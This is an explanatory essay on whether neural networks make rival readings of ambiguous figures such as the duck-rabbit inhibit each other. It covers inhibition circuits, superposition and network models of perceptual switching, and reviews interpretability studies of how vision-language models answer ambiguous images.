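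Units that detect left-facing dogs inhibit units in the next layer that detect right-facing dogs, and vice versa, so the inhibition is mutual even though signals only run forwards. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training produced this arrangement. The network could have used a cruder method and responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

The circuit may be relevant to the duck-rabbit, because the duck faces left and the rabbit faces right. If a network has similar pathways for anim heads in general, its duck and rabbit features could inhibit each other because the animals face opposite ways, rather than because they are different animals. An ambiguous figure whose two animals face the same way would help separate these explanations.

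Curve detectors in InceptionV1 show a simpler kind of opposition, since earlier detectors for opposing orientations inhibit them. The pattern of weights rotates with each curve detector's preferred orientation. The inhibition makes each curve detector more selective, but it comes from an earlier layer, so it doesn't show that the curve detectors inhibit each other.

### What weights can and cannot prove

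A negative weight means that more activation in the earlier unit lowers the later unit's total input, all else equal, but this may make no difference on real images. The earlier unit might never be active when the later one has any excitation to cancel, or the later unit might already be at zero. Signals can also take other routes. In the dog-head circuit, eyes and snouts affect the later head detectors through more direct connections as well as through the left-facing and right-facing pathways.

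The weights that Olah and colleagues display are also slightly simplified. Many connections in InceptionV1 pass through a small intermediate layer, and the researchers multiplied its incoming and outgoing weights to get a single number. This ignores the step that sets negative totals to zero. For example, a weight of −1 into an intermediate unit and +1 out of it multiply to −1, which looks like inhibition even when the intermediate unit is already at zero and the earlier unit has no effect through it.

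A better test is to change the weights. Olah and colleagues planned to do this for the dog-head circuit. In a simple version, a researcher would set the weights between the two pathways to zero and check whether the right-facing units became more active on left-facing heads.

The evidence is stronger for the curve detectors. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) showed that hand-built copies matched the originals on curves of many sizes and orientations. This supports their account of the circuit as a whole, but it doesn't show that every negative weight in the original matters.

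### Images that excite and inhibit the same feature

In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) studied how a network keeps a feature from responding to the wrong things. They asked, for example, what would stop a "banana" feature from responding to a duck's bill.

The images that make a feature's total most negative may reveal little about inhibition, because the network replaces negative totals with zero, so −1 and −50 have the same effect on later layers. In InceptionV1's first layer, these most inhibiting images do make sense. For a unit that responds to orange above black, for example, they show black above orange. In late layers, they seem unrelated to the images that excite the feature. Hamblin and colleagues showed people a feature's most exciting images and asked them to pick out its most inhibiting ones. People could learn to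 do this for the first layer but not for later ones.

The researchers therefore looked for "maximally tense" images, which strongly excite and strongly inhibit a feature at the same time. In these images, the feature would be wrongly active if the inhibition were absent. To find them, the researchers first calculate how much each unit in an earlier layer contributes to the feature's total, *f*:

Sᵢ = (∂f/∂hᵢ) × hᵢ

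Here hᵢ is the unit's activation, and ∂f/∂hᵢ is how quickly *f* rises as that activation rises. They then add up the positive and negative contributions separately:

E⁺ = the sum of all the positive Sᵢ

E⁻ = the sum of the sizes of all the negative Sᵢ

The feature's total is approximately E⁺ − E⁻. Suppose a banana feature f depends on earlier units h for yellow, curves and feathers, with derivatives ∂f/∂h of +2, +1 and −3.

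| Image | Yellow | Curve | Feathers | E⁺ | E⁻ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 3 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Duck | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 9 | −1 |
| Grey wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The feature is inactive on both the duck and the wall, but only the duck produces large positive and negative contributions that sum to just below zero. Without inhibition from the feather unit, the feature would respond to the duck exactly as it does to a banana. The researchers selected images with this same pattern.

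In real networks, the total is only roughly equal to E⁺ − E⁻, because the computation between layers isn't a simple weighted sum. Hamblin and colleagues tested the approximation on 20 randomly chosen output categories in several networks. It was very accurate when they measured contributions from most layers, but poor when they measured them from individual pixels.

For one of InceptionV1's curve detectors, researchers found two kinds of tense image, meaning images that both excite and inhibit the detector. Some contain a curve that excites the detector in one place and an opposing curve that inhibits it in another, which is easy to understand. In others, the same spot excites the detector through some earlier units and inhibits it through others. A map of the important regions doesn't explain these images, so the researchers generated new pictures that exaggerate only the exciting or only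 the inhibiting contributions.

### When overlapping features look like rivals

Superposition can produce the same pattern without rivalry. In the toy layer that stores three features in two units, a cat's face gives activations of 0.87 and 0.5. The car-front feature multiplies these by −0.87 and 0.5, so the two units contribute about −0.75 and +0.25 to it. A cat's face therefore both inhibits and excites the car-front feature, even though cats and cars aren't competing interpretations of the same image. The negative contribution cancels the false excitation from overlapping directions.

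Hamblin and colleagues trained small networks to compute the absolute values of six numbers. Twelve hidden units are enough to do this exactly, with one for each number's positive values and one for its negative values. With twelve units, each input affected only its own output, but as the number of units fell to ten, eight and six, inputs increasingly excited and inhibited unrelated outputs.

Some functions need inhibition even without overlap. A network can compute "exclusive or" with one hidden unit that adds the two inputs and another that is active only when both inputs are on. When the second unit is active, it has to cancel the first. The researchers found the kind of inhibition they were looking for in small networks that learned this function, but when they reduced the number of hidden units, irrelevant inputs produced the same pattern.

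In a large network, nobody knows in advance which features are relevant to each other. Hamblin and colleagues reasoned that overlapping directions should affect many features at once, so the same images would be tense for many of them. To test this, they divided the number of different images they had selected by the total number of selections. With ten images for each of 20 units, the result would be 1 if no image appeared twice and 0.05 if every unit had the same ten.

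For the images that excited InceptionV1's units most, the measure was close to 1 in every layer. For tense images, it fell substantially in the later layers. Superposition would explain the drop, but cluttered photographs might also be tense for many features because they contain so much. Under either explanation, tense images are least reliable as evidence of rivalry in the late layers, where one would look for duck and rabbit features.

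### Opposite ends of one direction

Some features that never occur together may not be separate features. Fel, Wang and colleagues found a few dictionary directions in DINOv2 that form nearly opposite pairs. One pair distinguishes white shirts from black ones, another vertical lines from horizontal ones, and another left from right.

The autoencoder's codes can't be negative, so it needs two directions to describe a quantity that can be positive or negative. Suppose a layer represents whiteness along a direction d, with +1 for white and −1 for black. A light patch at 0.8 has a code of 0.8 for d and 0 for −d, and a dark patch at −0.8 has the reverse. The network has one quantity, and neither end inhibits the other, but a researcher who looks only at the codes would see what looks like perfect mutual inhibition.

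The layer can't represent both ends of a direction d at once, because 0.5d − 0.5d = 0, which is the same as no information about whiteness. Two directions at right angles wouldn't have this limitation. The difference also matters for steering, because if duck and rabbit were opposite ends of one direction, subtracting "duck" from the activations would automatically add "rabbit". A researcher could mistake this for a rabbit feature recovering from inhibition, so it would make sense to check the angle between the two directions first.

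I doubt that many networks represent ducks and rabbits as opposite directions. The properties in DINOv2's pairs have natural opposites, but animals don't, and a direction can have only one exact opposite. If a network spreads *n* categories as far apart as possible, the cosine similarity between any two is −1/(n − 1). That is −1 for two categories, −0.5 for three, and about −0.001 for 1,000, which is almost a right angle.

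The angle between two directions is also a weak predictor of whether their features occur together. In DINOv2's dictionary, the similarity of two directions had a correlation of only 0.28 with how often they were active together.

Single neurons in the brain can also be excited by one kind of image and suppressed by another, though the two kinds don't seem to be opposites. Many neurons in V4, a middle stage of the macaque monkey's visual system, fire at a moderate rate when the monkey looks at a grey screen, and images can raise or lower that rate. Researchers trained networks to predict the responses of individual neurons, then ran more than a million pictures through them to find the images that excited or suppressed each neuron most. The images that most suppressed a neuron resembled one another but had no obvious relation to those that excited it. A neuron might, for example, prefer inward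 curves and be suppressed by green dots.

In V4 neurons, as in InceptionV1's late layers, the most inhibiting images seem unrelated to the most exciting ones. But a V4 neuron has a baseline firing rate, so it can signal suppression by firing more slowly, while many artificial units can't go below zero. Features that excited one V4 neuron often suppressed others, as one would expect if features compete. However, the recordings don't show whether the suppression comes from direct inhibitory connections, and most of the analysis relied on predicted responses.

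### Why a single pass cannot alternate

The dog-head circuit can amplify one pathway's slight lead until the other is fully suppressed, but it can't make the network switch between them. An ordinary feedforward network computes each layer once and then stops, so a suppressed pathway has no later step in which to recover. Running the same image again gives the same result because the network starts afresh.

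Adding random noise to the image would make the answers vary, but not as people's percepts do. Suppose each pass has a 50% chance of giving "duck", independently of the last. Half of all runs of the same answer would then last one pass, a quarter two passes and an eighth three. The shortest runs would always be the most common, whereas most of people's percepts last a moderate time. To alternate as people do, a network has to carry something from one moment to the next, and something has to end each percept.

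### A network that switches between Necker cubes

In *Neuronal Adaptation for Sampling-Based Probabilistic Inference in Perceptual Bistability* (2011), Reichert, Seriès and Storkey made a trained network alternate between the two readings of the Necker cube. The network was a deep Boltzmann machine, whose units switch on and off at random, with probabilities that depend on input from the layers above and below. Units in the same layer have no connections with each other.

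The network had three hidden layers of 676 units each. It learned from small black-and-white pictures of solid cubes, each with only one possible reading. The researchers then showed it the ambiguous cube and let the hidden units update repeatedly. They reconstructed an image from the hidden layers to see which reading the network had reached. Within a few cycles, it settled on one of the two readings and stayed there.

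They then added adaptation, which temporarily makes units less excitable and weakens connections that are more active than usual. After each cycle, a unit's excitability changes by the rule

b ← 0.95b + 0.001 × (average activity − current activity)

where *b* is a temporary addition to the unit's input, and activity is 1 for on and 0 for off. If a unit was on 10% of the time in training and is now on continuously, *b* approaches 0.001 × (0.1 − 1)/0.05 = −0.018. That is tiny, but a similar rule applies to every connection between two active units. With 100 active neighbours, the reductions could add up to about −1.8. For a unit with a total input of 3, this would lower the chance of being on from 95% to 77%.

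With adaptation, the network switched between the two cubes. Each reading stayed fairly stable for several cycles, and the durations had the same kind of lopsided distribution as people's. Units representing what the cubes have in common stayed active throughout. As a simple model of attention, the researchers reduced activity away from one of the inner corners. The reading that fits that corner then lasted 25% longer on average, and the other lasted about as long as before.

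This experiment also helps reconcile two theories of human switching. Gershman and colleagues explained switching as sampling, without a separate fatigue process. Reichert and colleagues agree that the network samples interpretations, but point out that such samplers often get stuck on one, and that adaptation helps them switch to another.

The result shows that a network can alternate without any inhibition inside a layer, since competition can occur through the connections between layers. Adaptation may not be necessary, because the same kind of network, trained with a different method, switched occasionally without it, although its reconstructed images were noisy. The researchers added the adaptation rule themselves, so the network didn't learn to alternate.

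### Other ways to make a network switch

*Rhythmic inhibition allows neural networks to search for maximally consistent states*, a 2015 paper, describes a model in which a percept ends differently. Only one unit in each group can win, and inhibition of the whole group rises and falls. After training, the network switched between two interpretations of an input that supported two conflicting angles. It favoured the angle that more of the inputs supported.

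There is some disagreement about whether noise is enough to cause switching. *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* (2026) proposes that constant noise moves the system between two stable states, one for each reading of the Necker cube. But *A Neural Chaos Model of Multistable Perception* reports that adding noise to a standard Hopfield network, a simple network that settles into stored patterns, did not produce repeated alternation. A chaotic version, whose activity was irregular but not random, did switch. Noise can cause switches in the two-unit model of rivalry, so the failure may have been specific to the Hopfield network.

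*A novel image-based neuronal network model framework for understanding visual multistability* (Hikino, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) presents a more realistic model of binocular rivalry. Photograph-like images drive separate pools of simulated neurons, each with 1,000 excitatory and 1,000 inhibitory cells. The excitatory cells in one pool activate the inhibitory cells in the other, and cells become harder to activate as they fire. The model switches irregularly between the images without added noise. But the researchers set the inhibition between pools by hand and gave each pool its own image, so the model can't show whether training on ambiguous images would produce such inhibition.

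### Inhibition that a network learned

Better evidence of learned inhibition comes from Wainstein, Whyte and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence from pupillometry, fMRI, and RNN modelling*. They had people watch a picture change gradually from one object into another, such as from a shark into a plane, and report when they saw the object change. The researchers then trained 50 recurrent networks, whose units influence one another over time, on a simplified version of the task.

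Each network received two numbers representing the evidence for the two objects. Over one second, the first number fell from 1 to 0 while the second rose from 0 to 1, and the network had to indicate which was higher at each moment. The networks were correct about 97% of the time. In each network, 80% of the units could only excite others and 20% could only inhibit them.

Training produced two clusters of excitatory units, one for each object, and inhibitory units that mainly targeted one cluster or the other. To test what the inhibitory units did, the researchers removed one group at a time. Removing those that targeted the currently dominant cluster greatly delayed the switch, while removing those that targeted the other cluster had a much smaller effect.

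The researchers also varied the networks' gain, which is how sharply a unit's activation rises with its input. Higher gain led to earlier switches. When they held the two numbers equal, oscillations in networks with slightly raised gain died down, with all the units partly active. At higher gain, the oscillations were strong, and units flipped between active and silent. When a simulation started with one cluster active and the other silent, the active cluster quickly went silent and the other became active.

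The removal experiments are stronger evidence than the weights alone because they show that inhibition affects when the network switches. But the researchers had required some units to be inhibitory, so training determined which units those inhibited, not whether the network had inhibition. The input was also just two numbers that already stood for different objects. A network given the duck-rabbit image has to find evidence for both animals in the same lines, and these experiments don't show whether it would learn to make the two interpretations compete.

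## What vision-language models do with ambiguous figures

Researchers have asked vision-language models what they see in ambiguous figures and, in a few cases, examined the models' activations. The models usually name one interpretation, as people do. But their activations often seem to contain evidence for both, which makes it less likely that one interpretation has suppressed the other.

### Early tests

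In an early comparison, *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images*, Panagopoulou, Melkin and Callison-Burch (2024) collected 29 ambiguous figures, including several versions of the duck-rabbit, and tested twelve models on them. For each figure, they compared the probabilities a model gave to two labels, such as "a duck" and "a rabbit".

Most models strongly preferred one reading. They tended to favour the duck over the rabbit, the two faces over the vase, and a Necker cube seen from above. Their preferences were more mixed for the young/old woman.

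The researchers then made 116 versions of each figure with different tints and levels of brightness. Most models' preferences changed little, even at the strongest settings, which left only a flat colour, so those preferences can't have come from the drawing. Rotating the figures had a larger effect, and so did rewording the question, at least in some models. Two models trained on the same pictures and captions but built on different language models sometimes had nearly opposite preferences.

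Panagopoulou and colleagues conclude that the language model's priors strongly affect which reading the vision-language model gives. The flat-colour result and the differences between language models support this. The comparison between changing the wording and tinting the image is less convincing, because a green duck-rabbit is presumably as ambiguous as a grey one.

They also conclude that models' preferences differ from people's first impressions, but they asked only three people, all students at an American institution. On the duck-rabbit, the models agree with most of the 300 people Wiseman and Watt asked. There is better evidence of a difference for the vase-faces figure, because an earlier study had shown eight versions of it to 70 people. People tended to see a vase in two of these versions, and the models didn't.

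### Recognising a famous picture

If a model was trained on web data, that data probably included the duck-rabbit along with an explanation of it. When the model answers that the drawing can be either animal, it may be repeating the explanation.

In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) tested eight vision-language models on pictures that resemble famous illusions but aren't illusions, such as an ordinary duck and two lines that really do differ in length. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini, the leading models among the eight, treated most of these pictures as illusions, and nearly all of them when the question began with "In the following visual illusion". That phrase is false, so the results with it may partly measure how readily a model accepts a false premise. But even without the phrase, the models treated some very simple control pictures as illusions.

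*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026), a later study of 15 models, similarly found that many give the same answer after researchers alter an illusion so that the answer should change. So it isn't enough to show a model the famous drawing and record what it writes.

The most thorough attempt to deal with this problem is *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?* by Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026). They used the *Harper's Weekly* duck-rabbit and 50 new pictures that no model could have memorised. To make the new pictures, they had an image generator produce drawings that look like a duck's head one way up and a rabbit's head after a quarter turn. They showed both views of 100 such drawings to another model, gpt-5-nano, five times each, and kept a drawing if the model identified each view correctly at least four times out of five.

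Each new drawing came with three unambiguous pictures in the same style: a duck next to a rabbit, the duck alone and the rabbit alone. These controls help separate the effects of ambiguity from a model's general tendencies, such as naming only one animal even when a picture clearly shows two.

No people judged the new drawings in this procedure. A drawing that is ambiguous to a model at some angle might look to a person like a badly drawn duck, so the results show more about how models handle conflicting evidence than about whether they interpret the drawings as people would.

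### Rotations, circles and hints

Takatsuki and colleagues tested nine models, five of them from the LLaVA family. They asked each model to list every animal in the picture, started its answer with "I see a", and measured the probability of each possible next word.

The LLaVA models all favoured the duck when the *Harper's* drawing was upright, but turning it by a few degrees could make the rabbit more likely. For the new drawings, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the balance between bird and rabbit words at different angles, and took the angle where it crossed 50% as the boundary between the two readings. Between 37 and 44 of the 50 drawings had a clear boundary, depending on the model. Rotating pictures of a duck next to a rabbit produced no such reversal, so rotation doesn't simply make rabbit words more likely.

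People also change their answer as the duck-rabbit rotates, but models may not change theirs at the same point. In *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) generated a series of pictures that gradually changes from a duck into a rabbit. The image classifiers they tested switched from duck to rabbit at a different point in the series than people did.

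In another experiment, Takatsuki's group moved a small red circle around the *Harper's* drawing. In all five LLaVA models, the rabbit became more likely when the circle was near its mouth, and the duck when it was near the bill. This pattern resembles a map of where people look when they see each animal. The other four models gave less consistent results. The LLaVA models share an image encoder, CLIP, which is known to respond to red circles, so their results aren't independent.

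The researchers also added hints to the question. "It starts with 'r'" made "rabbit" a more likely answer, and so did "It's Easter", much as the season did for people in the Swiss study. The image limited these effects. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model they studied most closely, letter hints raised the probability of the hinted animal to between 23% and 43% on the new drawings, but it reached only 3% to 5% on pictures that showed only the other animal.

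The hints probably work partly by changing the model's choice of words rather than its interpretation of the picture. When the picture showed only a rabbit and the hint was "It starts with 'd'", the model mostly named animals such as deer, dogs and donkeys. If the model were reasoning about the season, one would expect "It's not Easter" to reverse the effect of "It's Easter", but it didn't.

### Why models name one animal

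A model that gives "duck" a probability of 60% and "rabbit" 40% could still name both, by writing "duck" first and then "and a rabbit". To measure exclusivity, Takatsuki and colleagues therefore searched for the most probable continuations of the answer and added up the probability of those that named more than one animal.

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, this was only about 10% on the new drawings at their boundary angles, but at least 98% on pictures of a duck next to a rabbit. The question and the opening words were the same for both, so the model had no general difficulty with listing two animals. Even when the researchers made the answer to the *Harper's* drawing begin with "I see a rabbit", the model was more likely to end the sentence than to add the duck.

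One explanation is that the model treats the drawing as a single object, in which case listing two animals would be wrong. When asked how many objects there were, all five LLaVA models favoured "1" for the ambiguous drawings and "2" for the side-by-side animals.

The researchers then tried a figure-ground picture in which the shapes can form a raven or a bear. Here the two animals occupy different regions, so a viewer could reasonably count two. The five LLaVA models disagreed:

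| Model | Probability of answering "1" object | Probability of naming more than one animal |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 18% | 51% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 35% | 43% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7B | 60% | 45% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | 94% | 0% |
| Llama3-LLaVA-Next-8B | 84% | 0% |

The two models that were surest of one object never named both animals, which fits the explanation. But those two use Mistral and Llama 3, while the three models that often named both all use versions of Vicuna, so the difference could come from the language model in some other way. Among the three Vicuna models, the probability of "1" varies a great deal, but the probability of naming both animals hardly changes.

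A more direct experiment changed the activations. The researchers took one patch's list of numbers from a picture of two animals side by side and put it in place of the matching patch in an ambiguous drawing. They then measured two things:

- how much the score for "2" rose relative to "1" when the model had to count the objects
- how much the score for "and" rose relative to a full stop after the model had named one animal

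A few patches strongly raised both the count and the "and" that introduces a second animal, and most of these weren't the patches that best supported "bird" or "rabbit". So the model seems to use some of the same information when counting objects and when naming a second animal. The count itself may not determine the answer, since both could depend on a third property, such as whether the picture contains two separate outlines. In Llama3-LLaVA-Next-8B, some patches affected the "and" but had little effect on the count, so the count can't be the only factor.

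Wording can also make models less likely to name only one animal. When the prompt stated "There are two animals", the two LLaVA-1.5 models assigned between 37% and 56% of the probability to answers with several animals. Three of the other models hardly changed.

### Where the evidence for each animal is

The researchers used the logit lens to find the evidence for each animal inside LLaVA-1.5-7B. A language model's last step turns a list of numbers into probabilities for the next word. The logit lens applies this step early, to the list for a single image patch, to show which word the patch most supports. The researchers counted a patch as a bird patch or a rabbit patch if the word for that animal had a probability above 10% at some layer.

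The *Harper's* drawing had both bird and rabbit patches, in different places. When the researchers set the patches for one animal to zero, the probability of that animal's name dropped almost to nothing. This is much better evidence than the map alone, because it shows that the model's answer depends on those patches. When the researchers rotated the drawing or moved the red circle, the difference between the numbers of bird and rabbit patches roughly followed the difference between the two words' final scores.

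A model may not need two labels for the same lines in the duck-rabbit. Its evidence for the rabbit can come largely from the area around the mouth, and its evidence for the duck from the area around the bill. People have to reinterpret the whole head when they switch between the animals, but a model could use these patches as evidence for different animals without fitting them into one consistent interpretation.

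Takatsuki and colleagues expected hints in the prompt to change which image patches the language model takes information from. In a transformer, each text position produces a list of numbers called a query, and each patch produces one called a key. The better a query matches a key, the more information moves from that patch to the text. A hint about rabbits could therefore make the queries match the rabbit patches better.

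To test this, the researchers ran the model with an informative hint, such as "It starts with 'r'", and with an uninformative one, "It starts with 'x'". They then swapped only the queries that match the text to image patches. Swapping them accounted for about 3% of the hint's effect on the rabbit's score relative to the duck's.

Most of the hint's effect came through the text. In the middle layers, information from the hint moved to the position where the model was about to write its answer and affected the choice of word there. The visual evidence the model collected stayed mostly the same. This result held in the three LLaVA models where the test was possible.

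### Features for both readings at once

Agate looked for the two readings at an earlier stage, in the image encoder of LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B. The study began with 40 of the model's captions for each of 83 ambiguous figures. The captions clearly favoured one reading for 38 figures. For ten others, at least 95% of the captions committed to neither. For instance, the model described a Necker cube as "a wireframe drawing of a cube".

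For those ten figures, Agate then asked a question with two options, such as whether the cube was seen from above or from below. The model now chose a reading every time. Its choices were lopsided for seven figures, including most of the young/old women in this group, and close to even for three Necker cubes. Agate calls these three "force-balanced". (The paper's abstract applies the same label to the young/old figures, which doesn't match these results.)

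Agate takes the answers as a sign that the model had information about both readings all along. That may be right for the lopsided cases. But a model with no information about a cube's depth would also have to pick one of the two options, and it might well pick each about half the time.

The activations offer a more direct test. For each type of figure, Agate gathered unambiguous pictures of each reading, mostly from an image generator, and used a sparse autoencoder to find features that distinguished the readings. For the duck-rabbit, 15 features responded to ducks and 15 to rabbits. They separated the two very well. For a randomly chosen pair of duck and rabbit pictures, a typical duck feature was more active on the duck at least 99.7% of the time.

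Agate then averaged the 15 duck features and, separately, the 15 rabbit features on each duck-rabbit drawing. It counted a drawing as co-activation if both averages were above a threshold, which was true of 50 of the 69 drawings (72%).

The test's threshold is too low. For the rabbit features, it is the median of their average activation on pictures of ducks, so about half of the plain duck pictures exceed it. Since a duck picture will nearly always exceed the duck threshold too, about half of the pictures that show only a duck would pass the test for "both readings".

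We should therefore compare the 72% with about 50%, not zero. The results also vary greatly by type of figure. The last column below gives the probability of at least as many co-activations if each figure independently had a 50% chance of co-activation.

| Figure | Both sets of features active | Share | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duck-rabbit | 12 of 12 | 100% | 0.02% |
| Necker cube | 13 of 14 | 93% | 0.1% |
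| Young/old woman | 7 of 8 | 88% | 4% |
| Hidden faces | 10 of 15 | 67% | 15% |
| Vase-faces | 7 of 16 | 44% | 77% |
| Schröder staircase | 1 of 4 | 25% | 94% |

The top three types account for nearly all of the excess, with 32 of 34 figures. The other three have 18 of 35 (51%), almost exactly the rate expected for pictures with a single reading. So there is some evidence of co-activation for the duck-rabbit, the Necker cube and perhaps the young/old woman, and none for the vase-faces figure or the staircase.

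The probabilities likely overstate the evidence. The twelve duck-rabbits are versions of the same drawing, so if one exceeds the threshold, the others probably will too. The drawings also differ in style from the generated pictures used to set the threshold. If the rabbit features respond slightly to any simple line drawing of a head, all twelve could exceed the threshold even if the encoder does not represent them as rabbits.

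Unambiguous line drawings of ducks would be a better comparison, with the threshold set so that only 5% of them exceed it. Agate also leaves a check with randomly chosen features to later work. That check would show how often two unrelated sets of features pass the test together. I still think co-activation is likely for the duck-rabbit, mainly because Takatsuki's group used a different method to find patches for both animals in a related model and showed that the answers depended on them.

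### Steering the captions

Agate also tried to change the captions by steering. It multiplied the average of the 15 rabbit directions by a strength between 0.5 and 16, then added the result to every patch's activations. Agate checked that the captions were still fluent, since strong steering can make a model write nonsense.

Without steering, about 92% of the duck-rabbit captions, one for each of twelve drawings, described a duck. At the lowest steering strength, two of the twelve captions described a rabbit. Increasing the strength 32-fold, to the highest level, raised that only to four (33%). The rabbit features seem to influence the caption, but twelve captions are too few to show how large the effect is.

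Steering had mixed results for pictures with hidden faces. The share of captions that mentioned the face rose from 30% to 60% when Agate steered towards it. Steering towards the background never raised the share that mentioned the background above 50%, which was its level without steering.

For the young/old woman, steering never produced a caption that identified her as either young or old, even though seven of the eight figures had passed the test for co-activation. Steering did change the captions, and at the highest strength one mentioned exaggerated eyelashes and a large, flowing hair accessory. Agate concludes that the steering reached the language model but did not settle the reading, and that the reading is determined after the image encoder.

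A simpler possibility is that captions often leave out a person's age. "A drawing of a woman" would be a normal caption for an unambiguous portrait too, and Panagopoulou and colleagues found that few of their models mentioned age for these figures. Steering the encoder while asking "Is this a young woman or an old woman?" would be a fairer test.

The claim about where the choice happens also needs qualification. The duck-rabbit captions changed when Agate altered the encoder's activations, and in Takatsuki's experiments the answer changed with the balance of evidence in the image patches. The encoder seems to supply unequal evidence for the two animals, which the language model turns into a choice, so changing either the encoder or the language model can change the answer.

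### Larger and newer models

All of this internal evidence comes from small open models with at most about 13 billion weights. Researchers need a model's weights to run such experiments, and the companies with the strongest models don't publish theirs.

Ma and colleagues (2026) assembled AmbiBench, a much larger set of 2,238 ambiguous images. According to Agate, they strengthened certain attention heads in InternVL3-2B, another small model, and its accuracy rose from 29% to 42%. This suggests that the model had useful information about the images that it wasn't using in its answers.

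There seems to be no published test of how the leading models of late 2026 handle ambiguous figures. The closest is *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026), which tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 on 25 illusions, such as lines of equal length that look unequal. Watanabe left out ambiguous figures because they have no single correct answer.

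The study is still useful here because it helps distinguish seeing an illusion from remembering the usual answer. Watanabe made a new drawing of each illusion, a reversed version that should produce the opposite answer, and a control without the lines or colours that cause the illusion. A model that always answers "top" would match the direction of the illusion only half the time. When Sonnet could reason before answering and named one side as longer, larger or lighter, it chose the side that people do in 85% of cases on average, even after Watanabe had told it that the two were the same. When asked which line was *actually* longer, it almost never gave the illusory answer.

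So Sonnet's answers depend on the drawing, which is more than Ullman's results suggested for the models of 2024. But recognition of famous figures still plays a part. In one such figure, three notched discs make people see a triangle that isn't there. When Watanabe turned the notches outwards, which removes the illusion, both models still reported a triangle in at least 90% of cases. A leading model that describes the duck-rabbit as "a duck or a rabbit" might likewise be responding to the picture, its fame, or both.

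Results from LLaVA may not carry over to newer vision-language models. In Vadaei and colleagues' experiments with shapes on fogged mirrors, two recent vision-language models did far better than the image encoders. Larger models might also mention both readings more often because they have learned that ambiguous figures exist. Their answers would then be less exclusive, but this would tell us little about their features.

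Some newer models can crop or zoom in on parts of a picture while they work out an answer. Takatsuki and colleagues suggest testing whether such a model switches between the duck and the rabbit as it zooms in on different parts, as people may do when they move their eyes. The models they tested encode the picture only once, so if one changes its answer when asked to look again, it has either processed the same encoding again or randomly picked different words.

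### What coexistence implies for inhibition

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the scores for "bird" and "rabbit" both rise steeply in the later layers and remain high until the model writes its answer. Duck features therefore don't seem to inhibit rabbit features strongly in these models. If they did, the stronger features should suppress the weaker ones, as in the two-unit model of human rivalry. The answer alone doesn't show how close the other animal's score was.

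The model could also give a single answer without strong inhibition. It has to choose one word at a time, so it can't output "duck" and "rabbit" together. Treating the drawing as one object would explain why it doesn't add the other animal afterwards. This resembles the one-object, one-identity rule proposed for people, and the raven-bear results give it some support in models.

Co-activation doesn't rule out weaker inhibition. The natural experiment is to remove the duck patches and measure the rabbit's score. Its probability would be misleading, because the softmax would raise it when the duck's score fell, even if the rabbit's score stayed the same.

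A rise in the rabbit's score still wouldn't show that duck features lower the activation of rabbit features. The weights that a language model uses to collect information from the picture and the text also add up to a fixed total. Removing the duck patches could shift more of that total to the rabbit patches and raise the score without any such effect between features. Researchers could rule this out by holding the weights constant while they remove the patches. They could also lower the duck features directly in the image encoder and check whether the rabbit features become more active, after making sure that the two sets of feature directions don't point in opposite ways.
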